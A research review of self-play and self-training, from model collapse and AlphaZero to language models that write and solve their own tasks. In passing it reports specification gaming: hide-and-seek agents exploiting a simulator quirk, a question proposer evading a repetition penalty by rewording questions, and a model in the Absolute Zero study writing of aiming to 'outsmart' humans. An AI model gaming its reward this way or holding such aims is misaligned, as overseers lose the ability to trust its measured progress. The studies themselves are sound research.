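In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when models' output is added to the training data instead of replacing it. They trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. When each generation's output replaced the previous data, the models' predictions got steadily worse. When the output accumulated alongside the original stories, predictions stayed as good or improved slightly. With accumulation, a model that generates molecular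 structures also held steady over eight generations. An image model trained on faces still got worse, though much more slowly than with replacement, and stopped producing details such as glasses.

For linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data, they could calculate the difference exactly. If there are d input variables, T examples per generation and noise of variance σ², the error after n generations is

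with replacement: n × σ²d/(T − d − 1)

with accumulation: (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × σ²d/(T − d − 1)

If each generation's data replaces the previous data, the error after 100 generations is 100 times that of the first model. If the data accumulates, the error is only 1.63 times that of the first model and never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times. Data from generation i makes up only 1/i of the total, which reduces the effect of its noise on the squared error to 1/i². More data alone does not keep the error bounded. If each generation trains on a dataset as large as the accumulated one but drawn entirely from the latest model, the error grows without limit, though only logarithmically.

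Accumulation prevents runaway decay but doesn't produce improvement. In the regression example, the hundredth model is still worse than the first. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This is compatible with the result from Gerstgrasser and colleagues, because they asked whether errors grow without limit over many generations, while Dohmatob and colleagues asked whether additional data continues to help.

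Learning can also fade without a collapse. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) proves that if each round of self-training changes a model's output less than the round before, and the change in the output's variety does not grow either, the amount the model learns per round cannot rise. Outside data can break this pattern and raise that amount again.

### Filtering with a verifier

A model retrained on its own output can improve rather than degrade if that output is filtered first. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator on only 500 pictures of handwritten digits. In each of 40 rounds, the generator produced new pictures, a verifier scored how real they looked, and the generator retrained on the best 10% for each digit. The strongest verifier had trained on 60,000 real pictures. The researchers measured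 quality by FID, which is lower when generated images are closer to real ones. The best filtered generator reached 21.17, close to the 17.56 of a generator trained directly on all 60,000 real pictures. Without filtering, the images degraded severely.

The generator never trained on the other 59,500 pictures, but information about them reached it through the verifier's choices. The same thing happened when Yi and colleagues retrained a small language model on its own news summaries. Keeping only the summaries closest to the reference versions improved the model for several rounds before it levelled off. Retraining without this filter brought no real gain. People had written the references, so human examples still guided the training even though the model trained only on its own summaries.

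Yi and colleagues also explain the levelling off. In their regression model, the verifier has an estimate of the truth and accepts data close to it. Repeated filtering pulls the learner towards the verifier's estimate, and with enough accepted data the learner reaches it. A stricter verifier only makes this happen sooner. If the verifier is slightly wrong, the learner improves at first and then stalls or gets worse, and if the verifier is badly wrong, retraining does harm. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) describes a related problem, that a verifier with only a narrow set of data will select output that reflects that narrow set.

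The effect of filtering depends on what the filter selects for. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) ran ten generations of self-training with two language models of about 7 billion parameters each, and scored how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar grammatical structure. Without filtering, the score rose to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31. Keeping a random 70% of the passages did not prevent the decline, but keeping the 70% that a larger model rated best did. The larger model rated passages on tests such as whether a reader could extract answers from them. Both filters discarded the same amount of text, so the benefit came from using the larger model's ratings to choose what to keep.

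The verifier also has to stay tied to something outside the loop. Li and colleagues repeatedly retrained a model on its own verdicts about whether replies met a user's requirements, which it had to infer from the conversation. The replies never changed, but the model became harsher each time until it rejected nearly all of them. Each criticism looked reasonable by itself, so nothing inside the loop revealed the drift.

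Model collapse therefore shows that a model degrades if it keeps training on its own unfiltered output without retaining enough of the original data. It doesn't show that training on self-generated data must fail. AlphaZero's self-play worked because the rules of chess determined who had won each game. The amount of synthetic data matters less than having a reliable way to select which of it to learn from.

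### Schaul's three conditions

Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, sets out what a closed system would need in order to improve. The system contains a learning agent and receives nothing from outside. An observer outside it judges how well the agent performs but cannot send that judgement in. Schaul, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives three conditions:

- feedback: the system must contain its own signal of success, which has to be informative and stay in line with what the observer wants;
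- coverage: the agent's experience must keep including everything the observer cares about;
- scale: the agent needs enough memory and computation.

Good feedback does not ensure that an agent explores enough of the possibilities. The feedback may rank the best solution above all others, but the agent still has to find it. Language models that write their own tasks can have this problem when the tasks become too similar.

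Schaul illustrates the conditions with an imaginary system whose observer wants a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was then unproven. The system contains a proof checker and a collection of mathematical statements, and the agent earns a point for each new proof of a statement in the collection. The agent can also invent smaller results, or lemmas, and store them for reuse. As these accumulate, it can prove more of the collection, and eventually the Riemann hypothesis. Every result is derivable from the axioms, so the data processing inequality does not rule this out. But the design does not guarantee that the agent will find the right lemmas in a reasonable time, and people supplied the checker, the statements and the reward.

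Schaul claims that an agent can master any desired capability in a closed system if all three conditions hold. He argues for this without giving a proof or an experiment, and the claim should be restricted to systems that already contain the relevant facts or rules from which to derive them. No agent could learn how the 400 unread coins fell this way, because no feedback inside the system could depend on the result.

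Schaul acknowledges that mathematics also avoids most of the difficulty with feedback. But he argued in 2024 that, for language in general, no existing training method provided good enough feedback for a closed system. Predicting the next word gives a reliable signal only about text that already exists, and it is a poor measure of whether an answer is useful. Human judgements reflect what people want, but collecting them means the system is no longer closed. A model of those judgements can run inside a closed system, but the agent may learn to exploit the model's mistakes. Reinforcement learning can correct an agent's behaviour when the feedback is sound, but it cannot fix faulty feedback.

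Schaul proposes to replace the single, general judge with many narrow "language games", such as debates or negotiations, each with rules and a score that a program can compute. Scoring one game well is easier than scoring all uses of language. The agent could eventually invent games. The system would then need a way to choose which games are worth playing, and Schaul leaves open whether a simple measure, such as how fast the agent is improving, would be enough.

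## Self-play in games with fixed rules

Board games meet Schaul's feedback condition because their rules determine who has won. This makes them a good test of how far a learner can get without human examples.

### The AlphaZero loop

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero's training loop, which AlphaZero later used with small changes. The loop starts with a neural network that takes a board position and outputs a probability p for each possible move and a forecast v of the result, from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win). The network's parameters are random at first, so neither output is useful yet.

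Before each move, the program uses the network to look ahead. This procedure, called Monte Carlo tree search, runs 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation starts at the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c · p · √(N_total) / (1 + N)

Q is the average forecast from earlier simulations that tried the move, N is the number of times they tried it, N_total is the number of tries for all moves from that position, and c is a constant. The second term favours moves that the network rates highly and the search has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program includes the forecast in the average for every move that led there. Promising moves get more simulations. At the end, each move's share of the simulations becomes its probability in a new set, π, which usually favours much stronger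 moves than p does.

The program plays both sides of the game in this way, with some random noise so that it also tries unusual moves. When the game ends, the rules give the result z, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Every position then becomes a training example with two targets, π for the moves and z for the forecast. Training adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

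plus a small penalty on large parameters. Suppose the network gave a move a probability of 10%, but the search spent 800 of its 1,600 simulations on it. The target is then 50%, so training raises the network's figure. If the network forecast 0.2 and the player went on to win, the squared error is 0.64, and training raises the forecast too. The improved network makes the next search stronger, the stronger search produces better targets, and the loop repeats.

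The loop works because the network plays far better with search than without it. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games, the finished AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without. As long as such a gap exists, the network has a stronger player to imitate, and no human has to provide one.

### What the two programs achieved

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A second run with a larger network lasted 40 days and 29 million games, and the resulting program won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning algorithm but started from human games and hand-designed features.

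Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. The imitation network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours. The self-taught program rediscovered standard human corner sequences and later tended to play variations that nobody had known instead. It learned ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, only late in training, although they are among the first things human beginners learn.

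*AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reported 1,000 games against Stockfish, up from 100 in the original paper. AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It also won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, a champion shogi program, and 61% against AlphaGo Zero. Only the algorithm carried over from one game to another. *Learning to Play* points out that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

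### Why an equal opponent helps

A beginner who plays only grandmasters loses every game, whatever the quality of the moves, and so learns little from the results. The Elo model makes this precise. If f is a player's rating, the probability that v beats w is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(f(v) − f(w))))

where α is a positive constant. A small improvement in v's rating changes P at a rate of αP(1 − P). For equal players this is 0.25α. For a player who already wins 99% of games it is about 0.01α, so the same improvement has 25 times less effect on the results. At 99.9% it has 250 times less effect. The same applies to a player who nearly always loses.

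In self-play, the opponent improves at the same pace as the learner, so games stay close, small improvements show up in the results, and nobody has to arrange opponents in order of difficulty.

### When every step wins and nothing improves

Self-play trains each new version to beat the latest one. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, point out that this guarantees progress only if beating the latest version also means beating all the earlier ones. It does in a transitive game, where each player has a rating and the result depends only on the difference:

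φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

Here φ(v, w) is v's margin of victory over w, which is negative if v loses.

In rock-paper-scissors, no move can be rated above the others, because each beats one and loses to another. If a learner favours rock, the next version learns to favour paper, the one after that scissors, and the fourth returns to rock. DeepMind's article *AlphaStar* (2019) uses the phrase "chasing its tail" for an agent that cycles in this way.

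The disc game extends this to a continuous range of strategies, which is closer to the way a neural network changes during training. Each player is a point in a disc, and

φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁

If the disc is a clock face with a radius of 1, the player at 12 o'clock is the point (0, 1). The best reply is the player at 3 o'clock, (1, 0), which wins by 1 × 1 − 0 × 0 = 1, the largest possible margin. The best reply to 3 o'clock is 6 o'clock, then 9, then 12 again. After four wins by the maximum margin, the learner is back where it started, but a chart that compared each version only with its predecessor would show an unbroken series of wins. The player at 9 o'clock, reached after three successful rounds of training, loses to the original player by the maximum margin. Averaged over all opponents in the disc, every player scores zero.

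Most games are partly transitive and partly cyclic. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any two-player game of this kind is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one. Suppose A beats B by 2 points, B beats C by 2, and A beats C by only 1. In the transitive part, A, B and C have ratings of 1, 0 and −1, which give margins of 1, 1 and 2 for the same three matchups. Subtracting these from the actual margins leaves a pure cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by 1 point each.

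*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel et al., 2020) argues that the amount of cycling depends on skill. The spinning top's height represents strength, and its width the number of cycles among players of that strength. *JiangJun* (2023), a study of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, found this shape in more than 10,000 human games, with the most cycling at middling strength. It also found a cycle among successive versions of an AlphaZero-style program. AlphaGo Zero's rating, by contrast, rose smoothly throughout training, so the possibility of cycles does not always hold self-play back.

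### Populations and leagues

The usual remedy is to keep old versions and train against a mixture of them. If a rock-paper-scissors player faces all three choices equally often, it gains nothing by switching, so the cycling stops, but learning can stop too. In the disc game, once a population contains even weak versions of rock, paper and scissors, no strategy can beat an equal mixture of them, even though more decisive versions of all three remain undiscovered.

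Balduzzi and colleagues train each useful member of the population against the members it already beats or ties with. In rock-paper-scissors, rock becomes better at beating scissors, and the population spreads out. If members train on their weaknesses instead, rock becomes more like scissors to beat paper, and the population becomes less varied.

They tested this method on Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players each divide 10 coins among three areas and win an area by placing more coins there. A split of 5-5-0 beats 3-4-3, which beats 6-2-2, which beats 5-5-0. With the same computing budget, the new method did best and self-play did worst. Part of the difference came from comparing self-play's final agent with whole populations. When the researchers kept every agent that self-play produced, self-play slightly outperformed two of the three population methods in Blotto.

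The best-known use of a population is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy video game StarCraft II. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained a league of three kinds of agent:

- main agents, which tried to beat everyone and more often played the opponents that gave them trouble;
- main exploiters, which played only the current main agents and looked for their weaknesses;
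- league exploiters, which looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole.

AlphaStar, a system that plays StarCraft II, trained twelve agents for 44 days and saved almost 900 versions of them as players. The final main agents were rated above 99.8% of ranked human players. In smaller experiments, agents trained by plain self-play also reached a high rating, but they were more likely to forget how to beat their earlier versions.

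AlphaStar relied heavily on human examples. Every agent began as a network trained to imitate recorded human games, and this network alone ranked above 84% of players. During later training, the agents lost reward for straying too far from human play, and the exploiters periodically restarted from the imitation network. In a simplified test, the full method reached an Elo rating of 1,540, compared with 149 without human data, on a scale where a player that never acts scores zero.

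Exploration explains much of this difference. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse if it starts building aircraft, unless it happens to use them well over thousands of steps, with about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. DeepMind wrote that without prior knowledge there was "almost no chance" of finding successful strategies. That judgement, which concerned the methods and computing power of 2019, shows that a league of varied opponents was not enough to replace human examples, but it does not prove that StarCraft requires them.

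### Hide-and-seek and its six strategies

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) used self-play to train agents at hide-and-seek in a simulated space with walls, boxes and ramps. Each game had one to three hiders and one to three seekers. Hiders earned +1 at each step if no seeker could see any of them and −1 otherwise, and seekers earned the opposite. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers could not move and no agent earned a reward. Agents could grab objects or lock them in place, but received no reward for doing so.

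At first the agents simply ran and chased. The later strategies appeared in this order:

- after about 25 million games, hiders built shelters by moving boxes together and locking them;
- after another 75 million, seekers used ramps to get over the walls;
- about 10 million games later, hiders moved the ramps to the edge of the area and locked them there;
- after 380 million games in total, seekers climbed from a locked ramp onto a box and "surfed" the box to the shelter;
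- hiders responded by locking every box before building.

The researchers had expected the sequence to end when the hiders locked the ramps. The seekers' last new strategy, surfing, relied on a quirk of the simulator that the researchers had not anticipated. Agents could push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, so an agent standing on a box and gripping it could move the box too.

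Competition also replaced some human judgement. For comparison, Baker and colleagues rewarded agents for reaching unfamiliar situations instead of for winning. These agents moved boxes a lot only when the researchers measured unfamiliarity by the boxes' positions alone. When the measure used a fuller description of the world, the agents mostly ignored the boxes. In hide-and-seek, nobody had to specify which features were interesting, because using the objects helped the agents win.

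The rules help explain why the sequence ended. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it, and the hiders have time to lock things before the seekers can move. If they lock every ramp and box, the seekers have no tools left. Teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time before they could lock everything, so the seekers still had chances. Even so, Baker and colleagues concluded that the strategy space was "inherently bounded" and would probably not yield a seventh strategy. The skills were fairly specific to the game. On five other tasks in the same world, agents trained on hide-and-seek did slightly better than both comparison groups on three and worse than at least one of them on the other two.

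Clune's point about Go, that a player can learn only what the game contains, applies to every game with fixed rules. Scoring narrows the possibilities further, because a new way to lose or a more elegant way to win earns nothing extra. If a program ever reached perfect play, no later version could do better against it, and learning would stop. Self-play in Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, is far from that point, but self-play in hide-and-seek came close to the game's limit within a single research project.

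### Superhuman programs that lose to weak players

A program can also stop improving far short of perfect play without anyone noticing. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary solely to beat one frozen copy of KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns through an AlphaZero-style loop. The adversary started from random parameters and learned only from its own moves, using KataGo's network to predict replies when it looked ahead.

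Their first adversary was trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules used in training. The researchers blocked this trick and trained a new adversary, which got KataGo to form a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captured it. The new adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and still won 72% when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move.

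Neither adversary plays Go well. Both beat KataGo, which beats the best humans, but amateurs can beat both adversaries. This cycle should not occur if play becomes almost entirely transitive at high skill, as the spinning-top picture suggests. Human experts have learned the ring attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already started adding games that began from ring positions, some of which came from online players. Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender trained in turn, and they built a new Go program with a different kind of network, a vision transformer. All three defences failed against newly trained ring attacks:

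| Defended program | Positions searched per move | Win rate of new attack |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The retrained versions of KataGo did reliably beat the original adversary, and successful new attacks won less often than the original had. Another attack on the program from the nine-round experiment won 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% at 4,096. Defending against a known attack took little effort, but small changes to the ring, which a human would handle easily, made the attack work again.

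The transformer's failure suggests that the usual type of network is not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself, because a program that plays only against an opponent with the same strength and reasoning may gain little by exploring. A strategy that loses to amateurs will rarely appear in games between two strong copies, so neither copy gets much practice at refuting it. A program can therefore become strong through self-play without visiting large parts of the game. But lack of practice can't be the whole explanation, because the defended programs had trained on many ring positions and still failed on variations.

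A learning program found the ring attack without studying human games, after researchers gave it a different goal from ordinary self-play. These failures therefore do not show that only humans could have supplied the missing experience. Tseng and colleagues suggest that populations of varied opponents might automatically find such weaknesses and remove them through training, but they did not test this.

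### The inputs that remain

Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, called the program a significant step towards superhuman performance "with no human input". The technical paper made a narrower claim and listed the knowledge of Go that the program still used. Like AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero relied on the rules and on a network shaped to fit the board. It also used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position changes nothing important. AlphaZero dropped this assumption because chess and shogi lack that symmetry.

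AlphaGo Zero's developers also had to choose how to score games. Human scoring rules don't give a clear result if a game stops before the players have settled their boundaries, so the developers trained it with Tromp-Taylor scoring, a version designed for computers. KataGo trained with the same rules and was playing under them when it passed too early and lost.

In hide-and-seek, people supplied the physics simulator, the objects, the locking rule and the reward. They also penalised agents 10 points for going too far outside the play area, to keep their behaviour reasonable. Some hiders left the area anyway, using boxes as shields. AlphaStar needed the recorded human games and a commercial video game with units whose strengths and weaknesses balance one another.

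Silver and colleagues list what someone would have to replace before AlphaGo Zero could learn a different game. Self-play generates the moves and the opponents, but people have to supply any new game.

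## Language models that set their own problems

In self-play, people choose the game. A language model can take over some of that work because it can write problems as well as attempt them. In systems built on this idea, a proposer writes tasks, a solver attempts them, and a verifier checks the attempts. One model can fill more than one of these roles, and some papers call the proposer a challenger or a conjecturer.

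### Setting a problem is easier than solving it

A language model can learn from exercises it writes itself, even without a more knowledgeable teacher, because writing a problem and checking an answer often take less skill than finding the answer. For example, multiplying 101 by 103 is easy, but someone given only the product, 10,403, has to search for the two factors. A model that starts from the factors can therefore set a problem that it could not have solved if given only the product.

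*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) relates this gap to one-way functions, which cryptographers use because they are easy to compute and hard to reverse. The gap can also be too large. If each factor had 300 digits, the problem would still be easy to set and check, but the solver would fail every time and learn nothing.

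*Absolute Zero* builds its programming tasks around this gap. Each task starts from a program, an input and the output that the program produces from it. The solver sees part of this and has to supply the rest:

- in deduction, it gets the program and the input and predicts the output;
- in abduction, it gets the program and the output and looks for an input that produces that output;
- in induction, it gets some pairs of inputs and outputs with a short description, and writes a program that also works on pairs it has not seen.

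In each round, the model looks at a few of its earlier tasks and writes new ones that are supposed to differ from them. Python runs each proposed program. A task is valid if the program finishes without an error, avoids a list of risky software packages, and gives the same output when run twice. Valid tasks are stored and supply examples for later rounds. The same model then attempts the tasks, Python checks its answers, and reinforcement learning trains the model both to write tasks and to solve them. Running the program produces the answer, so nobody has to write an answer key. The process started from a single program, which returned its input unchanged.

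This training raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a model with 7 billion parameters, from 40.2 to 50.4 on mathematics and programming tests. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on code. Its final average was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparison model, which had trained on 57,000 problems that people had selected.

That comparison overstates the method's advantage, because the two models started from different versions of Qwen2.5. When *Absolute Zero* started from the same version as the other model, it scored 46.8 and the other model scored 48.6. In this test, training on self-set tasks worked nearly as well as training on human-selected ones. The scores do not show whether such training adds abilities or only brings out what the base model could already do.

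Larger models gained more: 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion. The average fell by only 1.4 points when the researchers trained the solver but not the proposer. It fell by 3.0 when they stopped showing the proposer its earlier tasks, possibly because the new tasks became less varied.

The researchers also reported a safety concern. While solving a task, a version based on Meta's Llama model wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The researchers concluded that a system that sets its own tasks still needs human oversight, although one strange passage is weak evidence of what a model would do.

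### Replacing the checker with a vote

Python can't check a mathematics question written in ordinary language, so Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, used a vote instead. They made two copies of a base model, one to propose questions and one to solve them. In each iteration, they trained the proposer first, then had it write 8,000 questions. The solver answered each question ten times, and they treated its most common answer as correct. They kept only the questions for which three to seven of the ten answers matched that answer, then trained the solver to give it more often.

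The solver can learn from its own votes because the vote is right more often than a single attempt. The researchers measured this by treating the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o as correct. On questions from the first iteration, the base model was right 48% of the time and the vote 79%. The vote plays roughly the same role for the solver as search does for AlphaZero's network, turning several weak attempts into a better target to learn from.

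Three iterations of R-Zero raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average mathematics score from 42.6 to about 49. Its scores on general reasoning tests also rose, although the paper's figures for this gain range from 4.8 to 7.5 points. Training the model on human-labelled problems alone brought it to 49.0, while training it with R-Zero first brought it to 51.3 at best.

### What the proposer is paid for

Both systems reward the proposer for tasks of suitable difficulty, but they define this differently. If s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, the proposer in *Absolute Zero* receives

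1 − s, or 0 if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails

In R-Zero, s is the share of answers that match the most common answer, and the proposer receives

1 − 2 × |s − 1/2|

minus a penalty if the question resembles others in the same batch. Suppose the solver succeeds in 2 of 8 attempts, so s is 0.25. The first formula pays 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The second pays 1 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, before any penalty.

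| Successful attempts out of 8 | Reward in *Absolute Zero* | Reward in R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

*Absolute Zero* gives the highest reward for tasks that the solver can barely manage. That is reasonable when Python supplies the answer, because even one success proves that the task is solvable. In R-Zero, if only two of eight answers agree, the question may be ambiguous or the official answer wrong. R-Zero therefore gives the highest reward when half the answers agree, which steers the proposer away from such questions.

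Both formulas measure how hard a task is for the current solver, not whether the solver learns from it. A task can be hard without teaching the solver anything useful, and several of the failures below happen for this reason.

### Gains that peak and fall back

R-Zero's improvement did not last. Huang and colleagues ran it on three sizes of Qwen3 and measured mathematics scores after each iteration of 15 training steps. The 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after the first iteration and the 1.7-billion-parameter model after the second. The 4-billion-parameter model improved for three iterations, then its score fell from 49.1 to 46.5 in the fourth. Larger models improved for longer, so a much larger one might improve for longer still, but the experiment does not show whether size can prevent the decline.

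The official answers that the solver trained on also became less accurate as the proposer's questions became harder. The share that were correct fell from 79% in the first iteration to 69% in the second and 63% in the third. In the third iteration, the solver from the previous iteration was right 45% of the time in a single attempt, so the vote's advantage over a single attempt had shrunk from 31 percentage points to 18.

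### Old skills in new words

Suppose a farmer has chickens and rabbits with 10 heads and 28 legs. If all ten animals were chickens, they would have 20 legs. Each rabbit has 2 more legs than a chicken, so the 8 extra legs mean there are 4 rabbits. The same calculation shows that a car park with 10 vehicles, all motorcycles or cars, and 28 wheels has 4 cars. Solving either question practises the same skill, although the two share few words.

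R-Zero's repetition penalty compares only the wording of questions within a single batch. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that the proposer avoided the penalty by rewording questions and repeating them across batches. The penalty fell during training, which made the questions look more varied, but repetition increased. GPT-4o judged 71% of new questions equivalent to an earlier one at the start of the run and 84% at the end.

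Their remedy is to compare questions by how they are solved. A separate coding model turns each question into a short Python program that solves it, with the apples and rabbits replaced by neutral variable names. Another model converts the program into a list of numbers, so that similar programs have similar lists. The system stores these lists and penalises a new question for being close to any single earlier question and for being close to the earlier questions on average. It also mixes old questions into the solver's training so that the solver can still answer them.

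Li and colleagues ran both systems for five iterations on Qwen3-4B-Base. R-Zero rose to 49.1 and then fell to 42.9, almost back to where it started. R-Diverse improved in every iteration and reached 52.6. On the 8-billion-parameter model, R-Diverse rose from 49.2 to 56.5, while R-Zero had fallen back to 53.1 by the end. When they removed R-Diverse's memory of earlier questions, the smaller model's score dropped by 3.0 points. Going back to comparing the questions' wording lowered the score by 2.1 points.

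This is good evidence that hidden repetition contributes to the decline. R-Diverse reduced the repetition but did not eliminate it, as GPT-4o still judged 53% of the questions in the last iteration equivalent to earlier ones. The system also needs two extra pretrained models to recognise a repeated skill, so it draws on more human-written material than the base model alone.

### Agreement mistaken for truth

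Rewarding a solver for agreement can make it collapse into consistent wrong answers, and many researchers have responded by designing better rewards. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of tasks in the training data matters more than the design of the reward.

One experiment trained Qwen3-4B-Base to predict the output of Python programs that the model had proposed itself. A strict filter accepted a task only if its program ran and gave the same output twice. With the filter off, any task in a readable format was accepted. The experiment tested each filter setting with two different rewards for the solver, one for matching Python's output and the other for agreement among 16 attempts. A repeat of the experiment used a tiny language of 15 operations on whole numbers, in which a program can never give two different outputs.

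| Reward for the solver | Filter | Accuracy on Python | Accuracy on the tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 14% | 53% |
| Correct answers | On | 71% | 61% |
| Agreement | On | 67% | 60–63% |
| Correct answers | Off | under 1% | 50–58% |
| Agreement | Off | under 1% | 18–38% |

On Python, every version without the filter collapsed. With the filter, even a solver rewarded only for agreement learned nearly as much as one rewarded for correct answers.

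The two rewards led to collapse in different ways. Under the agreement reward, the 16 attempts converged on a shared answer whether or not it was right. Within about 200 steps, the reward was close to its maximum and accuracy was close to zero. Ambiguous tasks made this worse because it was easy to agree on an answer to them. Under the reward for correct answers, the training data filled with programs whose output depended on chance or on how Python displays a number. Python's output was then no longer a reliable answer, so the reward stopped being informative.

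In the tiny language, a solver rewarded for correct answers stayed near its starting level even without the filter, because the language itself ruled out ambiguous tasks. The experiments by Pu and colleagues therefore support the claim that tasks must have definite answers, which either a filter or the environment can ensure, rather than their conclusion that filtering matters more than the reward. Their filter also relies on running the programs, so the "agreement" runs that succeeded still depended on an outside checker. R-Zero filters tasks only by how often the solver's answers agree, so it can't detect a wrong answer that six out of ten attempts share.

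The researchers then let a fraction of the failed programs through. When they let 5% through, the gap between the agreement reward and true accuracy during training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy barely changed. Test accuracy was still 65% with 20% let through, but fell to 0.4% with 40%. At that point, the average over a broader set of tests was still slightly above its starting level, so a team that watched only that average would have missed the collapse.

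In another run, the researchers kept the filter strict for 150 steps before introducing a 5% leak. By step 450, accuracy was 42%, compared with 67% for the strict filter. The same leak had done almost no harm when present from the start, which suggests that individual runs vary a good deal and the exact thresholds are uncertain.

### Tasks that are trivial or needlessly complicated

Proposers also drift towards tasks that are not worth solving. Liu and colleagues note that the proposer in *Absolute Zero* tended to write trivial programs that return their input. The proposer gets no reward for a task that the solver always gets right. But the system stores every valid task regardless of reward and shows stored tasks to the proposer as examples. This may help trivial tasks persist.

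A proposer can also make a task harder by cluttering it. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, found this in long runs on theorems written in Lean, a programming language whose proofs a computer can check. Their proposer increasingly wrote theorems that ended in a list of alternatives, such as "x is even, or y is greater than 3, or z equals 7". By the end, over 80% of its theorems had conclusions joined by "or", compared with less than 10% of the theorems they were meant to help with. The conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the usual length. Many of these theorems were hard enough to earn the proposer a reward, and the solver could prove them, but practising on them did little to help it prove others.

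### Self-Guided Self-Play

Bailey and colleagues designed Self-Guided Self-Play to prevent this. It adds a third role, the guide, which scores the quality of the proposer's theorems. The system also has a fixed goal, which is to prove as many as possible of 3,323 Lean theorems. All three roles started from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been trained extensively on Lean proofs.

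In each round, the proposer writes one simpler, related theorem for each target theorem that the solver has not yet proved. The solver makes eight attempts at each target and each new theorem, and Lean checks the proofs. The solver then trains on its correct proofs of theorems that it proved in at most half its attempts, so it doesn't keep practising easy ones.

The proposer's reward is a score for difficulty multiplied by a score from the guide. The difficulty score is 1 − s, as in *Absolute Zero*, except that the easiest 30% of theorems in each round also earn nothing. The guide's score is

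relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

Relevance runs from 0 to 5 and measures how useful the new theorem would be for proving the target. Complexity runs from 0 to 4, and a theorem whose conclusion is rated 3 or 4, such as one with many convoluted alternatives, gets a total score of zero and earns no reward. Redundancy is 1 if the theorem includes unnecessary assumptions and 0 otherwise. Suppose the solver proves a theorem in 2 of 8 attempts, and the guide gives it 4 for relevance, with a simple conclusion and no unnecessary assumptions. Its guide score is 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, and its reward is 0.75 × 7 = 5.25 before the system rescales the rewards for the round.

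The researchers ran this for 200 rounds, much longer than earlier experiments of the kind, and compared it with plain reinforcement learning on the target theorems. To estimate where each method would level off, they fitted a curve to the share of targets proved so far:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the number of proofs the model has generated, R₀ is the share proved at the start, and C_mid and B set when and how quickly the curve rises. A is the asymptote, the share the method would approach with unlimited computation. Self-Guided Self-Play had an asymptote 7% higher than that of plain reinforcement learning, and the share it proved passed the lower asymptote in fewer than 80 rounds. Plain reinforcement learning left 1,346 targets unproved after 4 million attempts. Self-Guided Self-Play proved nearly 10% of those, though it took 8 million attempts.

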